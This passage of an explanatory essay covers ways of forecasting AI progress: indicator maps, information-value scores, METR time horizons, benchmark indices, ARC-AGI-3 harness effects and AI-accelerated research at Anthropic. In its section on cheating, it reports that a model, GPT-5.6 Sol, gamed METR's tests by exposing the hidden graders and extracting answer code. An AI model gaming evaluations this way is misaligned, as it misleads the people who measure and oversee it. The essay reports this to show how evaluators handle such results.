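They illustrate the method with high-level machine intelligence, by which they mean AI that performs as well as an average adult on the key cognitive measures needed for economically relevant tasks. Cremer had already interviewed 25 experts from fields including computer science, cognitive science and neuroscience about what held machine learning back. Their answers supplied more than 30 milestones, among them causal reasoning, common sense and learning from small amounts of data. Cremer and Whittlestone then drew the arrows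 themselves and found three candidate canaries:

- abstract representations whose parts a system can separate, label and recombine;
- flexible memory, which lets a system store knowledge, retrieve it and use it in new situations;
- the ability to reason about things that can't be seen, such as number or intention.

The reasoning behind the map is easiest to follow for flexible memory. One arrow leads into it from compact representations, because a system can't efficiently store everything it perceives in full detail. Five arrows lead from it to other abilities. A system that can retrieve and alter what it has stored can reinterpret old data in light of new information, learn from data that keeps changing, and go on learning without starting again. It can also cope with rewards that come long after actions, because it remembers what it did, and it can reason by analogy, which requires comparing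 a new case with a stored one. An observer who trusted the map would therefore treat a breakthrough in flexible memory as a sign that these five abilities were likely to follow.

In principle, this method gives earlier warning than Etzioni's list, because it looks for advances that come before many others. Anyone who doubts a canary can also dispute a particular arrow in the map. But the map contains no dates. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that their method assumes some delay between milestones, and that one breakthrough could sometimes lead to very rapid progress on the next. They suggest that later versions include estimates of timing.

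The definitions are weaker still. The map doesn't specify how flexible a memory must be before that canary counts as collapsed. It also treats separable, reusable representations as a foundation for grammar and mathematical reasoning, and language models have since become very good at both. Perhaps the models acquired such representations and nobody recorded that the canary had collapsed, or perhaps they learned grammar and mathematics in some other way and the map was wrong to draw arrows from the representations to those abilities. We can't tell which without an agreed test for the representations.

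Cremer and Whittlestone call their map "far from definitive" because the method's value is supposed to come from debate among a varied group of experts. They also expect it to be less reliable for an event as abstract as high-level machine intelligence than for narrower ones, such as their other example, advances in language technology that would make it cheaper to manipulate voters. A wrong map could direct attention to the wrong research, and even a good one could speed up AI by showing developers what to work on. They still think an imperfect map is better than individual guesses, and that watching a few too many canaries is better than missing an important one. That seems reasonable if watching takes little effort, but less so if every canary's collapse triggers a major response.

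### Putting a number on an indicator

To know how worried to be when a milestone is reached, a person has to connect the indicator with the outcome they fear, which a map of dependencies doesn't do. The *value of information* of a question is how much someone expects its answer to change their belief about another question. It depends on how far each answer would move the belief and how likely each answer is.

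The formula Rosenberg and colleagues give in an appendix uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. They calculate how far the person's belief would move if the event happened and how far if it didn't, then average the two, weighted by the probability of each outcome. This average equals the expected fall in entropy, which is how McCaslin and colleagues describe their own scores. The entropy version is easier to calculate by hand.

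Entropy measures uncertainty. For a yes-or-no question with probability p, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This equals one bit when p is 50%, and zero when p is 0% or 100%. If U is the catastrophe and C is the event that might serve as an indicator, then

value of information = H(P(U)) − [P(C) × H(P(U given C)) + P(not C) × H(P(U given not C))]

Dividing the result by H(P(U)) expresses it as a percentage of the maximum, which is what a person would gain by learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen.

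Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the scale with someone who sees a 25% chance that by 2100 AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse that lasts at least a million years. This person gives some event a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, their estimate of the chance of catastrophe falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%.

1. The entropy of the present belief, 25%, is 0.811 bits.
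2. The entropy would be 0.335 bits at 6.2% and 0.878 bits at 29.7%.
3. The expected entropy is 0.2 × 0.335 + 0.8 × 0.878, or 0.769 bits.
4. The expected fall is 0.811 − 0.769, or 0.042 bits, which is about 5.2% of 0.811.

In this example, the more likely answer moves the person closer to 50%, so it leaves them less certain than before. Their uncertainty has to fall only on average across the two answers.

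A sceptic who starts at 1% might also give an event a 20% chance, and move to 3.37% if it happens and 0.41% if it doesn't. The entropy is 0.0808 bits now and 0.0733 bits in expectation, a fall of about 9.3%. This fall is smaller than the worried person's in absolute terms, but it is a larger share of a smaller starting uncertainty. Rosenberg and colleagues offer these two cases as equivalents of scores they found. For each participant's single most informative question, the median score was 5.29% in the concerned group and 9.53% in the sceptical group. The entropy formula reproduces both scores closely, and the small gaps are consistent with rounding in the examples.

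Even the best questions have these low scores. A person's favourite indicator for 2030 would typically remove less than a tenth of their uncertainty.

A dramatic but improbable event usually scores badly under this formula. Suppose the person who starts at 25% considers an event that would raise their estimate to 90% but has only a 0.5% chance of happening. The event almost certainly won't happen, and its absence will lower their estimate by only a third of a percentage point. The score is about 0.9% of the maximum, roughly a sixth of the score in the first example, although the event would move the estimate more than three times as far.

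The sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study considered two AI disasters by 2030, the first killing at least 10,000 people or doing $1 billion of damage, and the second ten times as bad within three years. The median sceptic would put existential risk at 1.3% after such disasters, against about 0.1% without them. But their median probability for the disasters was 0.25%, and the question's median score was 0.01%. People should certainly pay attention if the disasters happen, but the low score means they are a poor indicator to wait for, because they will probably never happen and people would learn almost nothing from their absence.

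The score leaves out timing. An answer the day before a catastrophe counts as much as one twenty years earlier, so anyone who wants a warning has to check lead time separately.

### Asking experts for events and forecasters for scores

McCaslin and colleagues combined this measure with interviews. They spoke to 21 experts, most of whom worked on AI risk, and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee first estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, meaning that the population falls below 5,000 with AI as a proximate cause. The interviewer then asked for an event that had at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, such as 2030, and would greatly raise the estimate, and usually for later events that would raise it further. The result is a *conditional tree*, a diagram in which each branch shows how likely an event is and what the risk would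 be if it happened.

Question-writers turned the suggestions into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each. The researchers chose a smaller set based partly on these quick judgements, and the same superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each question in it. The superforecasters were sceptical about AI risk, with an average estimate of 0.25% for extinction by 2100. They also rated ten popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold Markets, for comparison with 13 questions from the interviews. The table shows the five highest-scoring questions from each group.

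| Question | Source | Average score (share of maximum) |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050, and the world's response doesn't noticeably reduce the risk of a repeat | Interviews | 6.34% |
| By 2030, AI systems stop many people from using their money, voting, moving freely, going online, or getting some kinds of housing or work | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years before 2030 | Interviews | 1.68% |
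| Developers shut down an expensive AI by 2050 after it seeks power | Interviews | 1.59% |
| Experts conclude by 2030 that extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible at fairly low cost | Interviews | 1.37% |
| OpenAI announces by mid-2027 that it has solved the core problems of aligning superintelligence | Popular | 0.28% |
| AI passes the Turing test set out in a bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor | Popular | 0.27% |
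| Brain emulation | Popular | 0.23% |
| AI reaches parity with human intelligence before 2040 | Popular | 0.14% |
| Restrictions on computing power | Popular | 0.13% |

Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025). Among later questions they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = .10). McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is a little unfair to the forecasting sites, because people there often choose questions that interest them in their own right, not as clues to something else. Popular questions about AI-made films and about language models playing chess scored 0.00%.

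The superforecasters gave human-level intelligence a 53% chance of arriving by 2040, but on average its arrival would not have changed their estimate of the chance of extinction. Like Jerry Kaplan, these forecasters would probably learn little about the danger from Etzioni's canaries. The sceptics tended to learn more from events in which AI did concrete harm.

But indicators based on harm that has already occurred give little early warning. A yes to the top question in the table requires a million deaths, and a yes to the runner-up requires AI to have taken basic freedoms from a substantial number of people, for example by keeping 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from voting in a national election. The question about pathogens may be more useful, since experts could reach that conclusion before anyone had used a pathogen as a weapon. It was also the question that the superforecasters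 most agreed was informative, although no individual scored it above 5.2%.

### How much weight the scores can bear

One person can dominate an average of eight forecasters. The 3.55% for lost freedoms comes mostly from a single respondent, for whom the question scored 25% of the maximum. This respondent gave the event a 0.5% chance, but thought it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. Multiplying 0.5% by 10% gives 0.05%, so half the extinction risk this person saw lay in worlds where the event happened. This is how an improbable event can score well. The other seven respondents average about 0.5%, still above the best popular question but by much less. One strong opinion also raised the top score of 6.34%.

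McCaslin and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any two individual questions, so the order within the table means little. The claim that the method as a whole beats popular questions is stronger, but it applies to a selected group. Most of the 13 questions had passed a screening, partly by the same superforecasters, while the popular questions were chosen only for their popularity. Two of the 13 were drawn at random from the bottom half of the screened list, and they scored 0.02% and 0.26%, no better than the leading popular questions. An hour with an expert evidently doesn't guarantee a good indicator, and some of the method's advantage comes from discarding weak questions afterwards.

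The results also depend on whose mind is supposed to change. Eleven concerned experts, whose average estimate of extinction risk was about 17%, answered random subsets of the main questions. The absence of aligned AGI by 2070 scored highest among them, at 14.7% of the maximum, compared with only 0.4% among the superforecasters. The popular question about human-level intelligence scored 4.2% among the four experts who saw it, more than any of the questions that resolve by 2030. The experts rated only two popular questions, so the evidence that questions from interviews beat popular ones comes from the sceptics. The lost-freedoms question ranked first among the 2030 questions in both groups, which makes it the best candidate for an indicator that both would accept.

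Judging by the experts' answers, questions that resolve sooner are also less informative. Those resolving by 2030 averaged 0.6% of the maximum, compared with 5.9% for later ones, and the difference remained when any single question or respondent was removed. If this pattern holds more widely, anyone who wants a warning within a few years has to accept a much weaker one. The superforecasters' scores showed no such pattern.

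A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary raised a different problem. The experts thought extinction much more likely in worlds with a warning shot, a harmful or alarming event that reveals the danger, than in worlds without one. But a warning shot might also reduce the risk by frightening governments into acting. Rosenberg and colleagues think that most participants in their study answered by imagining the whole world in which an event occurs. If so, the participants treated the event as evidence that AI is dangerous, and their estimates already include how people respond to it. A warning shot can be a sign of higher risk and still reduce that risk, so we can't tell from the scores whether the event itself would make extinction more or less likely.

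The forecasters were also predicting their own reactions, and people may not react as they expect. Between the main survey in July 2023 and a follow-up in early 2024, two superforecasters raised their estimates of extinction risk about fourfold, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that events in those months, or thinking through scenarios, may explain the change. Either way, something other than a listed indicator moved these two forecasters more than most of the indicators were expected to.

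The follow-up asked seven superforecasters about four leading indicators: mass deaths, lost freedoms, feasible pathogens and power-seeking. If all four happened, they would on average multiply their estimate by 10.7. If none did, they would cut it to about 30% of its current level. So a few indicators can move even sceptics a long way in either direction, although all four happening is much less likely than any one of them.

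McCaslin and colleagues recommend asking fewer questions per interview in future, because the full process is so laborious. Someone who only wants to test their own views can skip the interviews and write down three numbers: their present estimate of the danger, the chance of an event, and the estimate they would hold if it happened. Those numbers determine the estimate they should hold if it doesn't happen, and if that figure looks absurd, one of the three is wrong. It is best to do this before the answer is known, when there is no result to explain away. McCaslin and colleagues similarly suggest checking in 2030, when the first questions resolve, whether their own forecasters change their minds as they said they would.

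## How to measure progress toward general intelligence

General ability has no natural unit, so researchers instead measure the length of task that an AI system can complete, its scores on tests, and how much it contributes to AI research. All three rose steeply in 2026, but they give very different impressions of what the systems can now do.

### The length of task an AI system can complete

A *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Private philanthropies provide most of its funding, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, and the major AI companies give it free computing credits. METR describes the method on its results page,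 *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt each task. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses other evidence, such as an expert's estimate.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times. Automatic checks and human reviewers look for successes that the agent got by cheating.
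3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the work is. Agents usually finish such a task several times faster than a person would.

The curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, which gives it a simple form. If h is the 50% horizon and t is the time the task takes a person, then

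odds of success = (h ÷ t)^k

where k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% one. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, at about 12 hours and its 80% horizon at about 70 minutes. Those two points make k about 0.6. The same curve then predicts 90% success, or odds of 9 to 1, only on tasks of about 18 minutes. Someone deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised would care more about the shorter figures.

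*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's 50% series up to Claude Opus 4.6. The last value comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which quotes METR's result.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 6 hours |
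| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The recent values are much less certain than the early ones. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and Lee quotes METR researcher David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, so METR had few left that could show where the model's success rate dropped below half. METR acknowledged in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. It now warns that any value above 16 hours measured with that collection is unreliable.

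A model's estimated time horizon also depends on the tasks used. GPT-5's was about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks, compared with about three hours in Lee's series. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger collection of tasks in January, most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals. In November METR added much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of public models on these tasks. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

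### Cheating, and the people behind the clock

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a horizon can depend on what counts as success. In June 2026, METR (2026) caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to expose the tests that would judge its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

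- 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule (95% interval 5 to 40 hours);
- 71 hours if METR discards the attempts that involved cheating (13 to 11,400 hours);
- more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success.

The middle interval extends to more than five years of full-time work because discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The usual rule is also flawed, since a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded, partly from other test scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published evaluation, although METR says it didn't change any conclusions because of their review.

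The human times are another source of error. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus praises the care that went into the tasks but thinks the exercise rests on "a flawed premise". In *The latest AI scaling graph*, he objects to rating a problem's difficulty by how long people need to solve it, and to enthusiasts who generalize from a graph about programming to most cognitive work.

The statistician William Fithian has since tested how well the time people take on a task predicts its difficulty for AI, using data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems (*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, 2026). Tasks that took people longer were generally harder for AI, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where extra time made little difference. Human time is therefore a better guide than Marcus suggests, but multiplying a horizon by ten isn't always the same advance. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is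 much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and most of the rise from GPT-4 to o1 was within the easier 2-to-30-minute range.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined METR's timings of people doing the tasks. METR averages only the successful attempts, and including the failures raises the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes the trend more trustworthy than any single horizon, though the doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin also complains that METR timed a small and biased sample of its peers.

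These measurements all concern software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other kinds of work, including self-driving and operating a computer. The trends were similar but the horizons differed, and METR expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A single time horizon therefore cannot show how close AI is to general intelligence.

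### Test scores and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Tests with fixed questions cover more subjects, but they eventually reach *saturation*, meaning that systems score so high that the test no longer distinguishes between them. According to Anthropic, scores on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce the results of published research from the original code and data, rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to saturation fifteen months later. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that tests designed to stay difficult for years now saturate in months.

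Test designers can't easily make a benchmark both precise and useful across a wide range of ability. *A benchmark is a sensor* gives the example of a test with 1,000 questions. If the questions are all about equally hard, the test measures precisely, but only for systems near that level. If their difficulty varies widely, the test stays useful for longer, but its scores are noisier because it has few questions at any one level.

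Saturation is easy to see because the best scores bunch together near the top. Faulty questions are harder to spot, and they can keep scores below 100% however good the systems become. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema and colleagues (2024) rechecked part of a popular exam covering 57 subjects and estimated that about 6.5% of its questions contained errors. They found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked. Someone has to read the questions and answers to find such faults, and the questions that strong models keep getting "wrong" are a good place to start.

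A model may also have seen the questions during training. Researchers can check for this by writing new questions of the same difficulty and seeing whether scores fall. Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this for school arithmetic in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Accuracy fell by up to 8% for some models, but very little for the leading models of the time. METR tries to prevent the problem by keeping most of its tasks unpublished.

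The research group Epoch AI deals with saturation by combining many tests. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models on one scale using 41 tests, even though few models have taken all of them. Epoch links the tests through models that took more than one. If the same models do well on test A and badly on test B, then B is harder, and Epoch can use that difference to compare a newer model that took only B with an older one that took only A. Epoch estimates a capability C for each model and a difficulty D for each test by finding the values that best fit all the scores together. The expected score follows a logistic curve in C − D, so it is 50% when the two are equal.

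Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* compares index values with scores on individual tests. GPT-5 nano, at about 139 on the index, solved 8% of the problems in one version of FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, while GPT-5 mini, at about 142, solved 19%. Epoch AI put GPT-4 at about 126, GPT-5 at 150 and, in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 167. A single value means nothing by itself, as with an IQ score. Epoch AI says a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

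That last claim is open to dispute. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing measure has units that always stand for the same amount of ability. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* adds human results and runs into another problem. Some tests are trivial for people but hard for AI, so no single ranking of tests by difficulty can be right for both. The index works reasonably well for comparing models but poorly for measuring the distance to AGI, where a few serious weaknesses could matter more than a high average.

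### ARC-AGI-3 and the two scores of GPT-6 Astra

ARC Prize designs its tests around tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. Its latest, ARC-AGI-3, is meant to prevent systems from succeeding through memorised skills. Its turn-based games are unfamiliar and come with no instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the goal, learn how the game behaves and plan how to win. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play them and counted the actions they needed, so that it could compare how efficiently AI and people learn. When it released the test in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored about half a percent.

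In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for Astra on the same set of games, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came from the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the test. With the Standard harness, which is used for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories so that the model could reuse earlier work. Reasoning effort, in the table below, is a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

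| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra benefited far more from keeping its earlier reasoning than from extra reasoning effort. It did better in the Provider Adapter harness with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. OpenAI had seen the same effect with an older model in July and described it in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

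The size of the advance therefore depends on which scores someone compares. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that same harness, which is still a very large gain. But the 99.9% may be more relevant to someone worried about what AI could do in the world, since companies and criminals will both use a model with the best tools they can find.

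ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. When it launched the test, it said that saturation would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, while real problems are often open-ended. But Astra, using the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead of machines on this measure.

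A low score on ARC-AGI-3 was good evidence that AI still lacked something people have, but a high score is weaker evidence for AGI because AI could still lack abilities that the games don't test.

### How much AI research AI does

If AI can improve AI, progress could speed up a great deal, so AI companies have started to measure how much AI contributes to its own development. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

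The share of the work that Claude leads is not the same as the gain in speed. If that 26% took no time and everything else took as long as before, the whole would take 74% of the original time, a speed-up of only about 1.35 times. But Claude can also speed up work that people lead, which the 26% leaves out.

Anthropic has a separate measure of speed, which asks whether AI has accelerated research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Its August risk report found no sustained acceleration of that size, and it invited METR to check. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes the eleven-week investigation that followed. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors.)

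METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave a higher estimate than Anthropic's. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes its main finding that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the difference from August may be due to timing, because METR had data on newer models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that finished training between July and October.

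The main published evidence of a speed-up is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to the use of AI. It is very unsure of that number, but confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause.

METR saw internal data few outsiders have seen and interviewed about 15 key staff. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so readers have to take much of the argument on trust. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also gives reasons for caution that don't depend on the redactions. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make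 later progress look faster.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer who doubts the more dramatic forecasts, says in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR's finding about training doesn't fully address this explanation, since a company can also spend more on staff and experiments.

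Asking staff how much AI helps them is less informative. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticized, among other things, the sample size and question framing of a staff survey. By October, Anthropic's employees said in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR called the polls very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR's own estimate for the company was about one-sixth as large.

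### From test tasks to useful work

OpenAI has published a more direct measure, the share of real research tasks that its agents complete without help. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, success on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, and success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied by type of work, at 79% for tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 35% for those that involved launching one. These are OpenAI's own estimates, and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that the accompanying figures on research activity don't independently establish faster scientific progress.

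Naam uses the same data to argue that METR's graph makes AI look far more useful than it is. He calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks up to about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous or impossible tasks. People often estimate a new model's time horizon from its ECI score, using the rule of thumb that every five points doubles the 80% horizon. Naam finds these estimates 33 times too long for OpenAI's work and 41 times too long for Google's.

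Much of that gap could arise because METR times people who are new to a project. Naam accepts that a specialist might be up to ten times faster, but even the full factor of ten would leave the estimates three or four times too long. The rest may be because real work is messier than METR's tasks. Witkin points out that agents in those tasks don't have to deal with other agents, and that their mistakes seldom have serious consequences. METR itself has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when they are scored on the whole result rather than only on whether it passes automatic tests.

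Naam is right that agents are nowhere near reliable enough to do OpenAI's research unsupervised. OpenAI's figures also show that success on the longer tasks more than doubled in seven months. Naam replies that the 80% horizon grew much more slowly over those months than the forecasts implied. A company can get a lot of value from an agent that fails half the time if its failures are easy to detect, but the 80% horizon is the better guide for work that nobody checks.

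In its November update, METR also tried to measure judgement. Its researchers asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A computer can't check the answers to either task, so the results depend on human opinion, which for the evaluation designs was that of METR's own staff. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the more open-ended tasks, was not surprised by the failures. Developers train models largely on problems with checkable answers, such as coding and mathematics. Choosing a good research question, the first of Etzioni's canaries, is much harder to train.

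## How to turn measurements into dates

A forecaster needs a starting value, a growth rate and a threshold to turn a measurement into a date. METR's time horizons provide the first two, so many forecasts begin with them. Witkin quotes the AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, calling METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Forecasters have to choose the threshold themselves, and their choices differ widely.

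### From 16 hours to a working month

Suppose the threshold is software work that would take a skilled person a month, or 167 working hours. Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours. To get from 16 hours to 167, the horizon must grow 10.4-fold, or 3.4 doublings.

METR originally estimated a doubling time of seven months. In January 2026 it estimated 89 days for the period since 2024, and several later readings were near four months. For unsupervised work, the 80% horizon is a better starting value. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives this as 3 hours and 6 minutes for the same model, which is 5.8 doublings short of a working month.

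| Doubling time | From 16 hours at 50% success | From 3.1 hours at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months (early 2027) | 17 months (autumn 2027) |
| Four months | 14 months (mid-2027) | 23 months (early 2028) |
| Seven months | 24 months (spring 2028) | 40 months (summer 2029) |

A newer starting value gives a similar answer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's November update found that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles every 3.6 months. If "a working week" means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, models would reach tasks that take a working month after just over two doublings, or about seven months.

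The calculation assumes that:

- the starting value is right;
- the doubling time stays the same;
- no pause, law or shortage of chips slows development;
- success on METR's tasks carries over to real work;
- month-long software tasks are the right finishing line.

An error in the starting value changes the date least. If the true horizon is half or twice the estimate, the date moves by one doubling time, or three to seven months. Still, METR calls any measurement above 16 hours on its older tasks unreliable, and Mythos Preview's 16 hours is only a lower bound. For the much longer tasks in the November update, Newsroom America describes the human completion times as estimates.

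A change in the doubling time matters more. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, calculates that horizons now grow about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicts that the slower pace will return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) uses a large share of computing budgets. While that share was small, companies could expand it much faster than the budget as a whole. If the 80% horizon doubled every four months for one year and every seven months after that, it would reach a working month after about 31 months.

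The pace could also increase, because AI now helps to develop AI. Infobae reports that METR, after its investigation at Anthropic, saw no evidence of important obstacles in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, though METR said it was not confident about this. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting at four months, the 80% horizon would reach a working month after 18 months and become infinite after 40. A small disagreement about whether doublings are getting shorter can therefore lead to enormously different forecasts for later dates.

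### Real work and other finishing lines

Naam found a 33-fold gap between METR-based estimates and OpenAI's real research tasks. If the gap stayed constant, it would delay the forecast date by only five doublings, or 20 months at four months each. He accepts that exponential growth soon makes up for such gaps, but argues that this one is widening.

OpenAI's published success rates for tasks of two to four hours and four to eight hours allow a rough check. Fitting METR's curve to them gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March 2026 and a little over two hours in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. Two groups of tasks are thin evidence, and neither includes tasks under two hours. But the results suggest that both sides could be right, because agents could be improving quickly at longer tasks while remaining unreliable on short ones.

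We can also extrapolate from how often AI succeeds at tasks of a fixed length. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI's performance on over 6,000 text-based job tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, success rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, models will complete most text-based tasks with 88% to 97% success by 2030, though only at minimally sufficient quality. Mertens and colleagues found that ability improves broadly and gradually, with little sign of sudden jumps on narrow sets of tasks. Gradual improvement gives people more time to notice the change, but it doesn't identify a date when AI becomes general.

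The AI Futures Project has become less satisfied with time horizons. It wants to predict when AI will reach the *Automated Coder* milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group says it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to that milestone, or whether any finite horizon would. In August 2026 it gave most weight to a different measure, *coding uplift*, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers.

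The simple version of the calculation assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially, since an uplift of one means AI doesn't help at all. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

This endpoint is clearer, but nobody knows the starting value well. Kokotajlo treats an uplift of 1.04 as something like a lower bound, based on a METR study that METR thought was biased downward. The calculation gives 44 months from that starting value. Anthropic's staff estimated an uplift of 4 in an April survey, which would shorten the time to 13 months. Much of the evidence for the growth rate comes from the same kind of survey, and METR considered Anthropic's later staff polls very weak evidence.

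The group also extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But the same three people chose the parameters for each method. They admit that they may have subconsciously favoured their existing views, and Eli Lifland, one of the three, saw results from the simple uplift model before setting his uplift parameters. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if separate teams had reached it.

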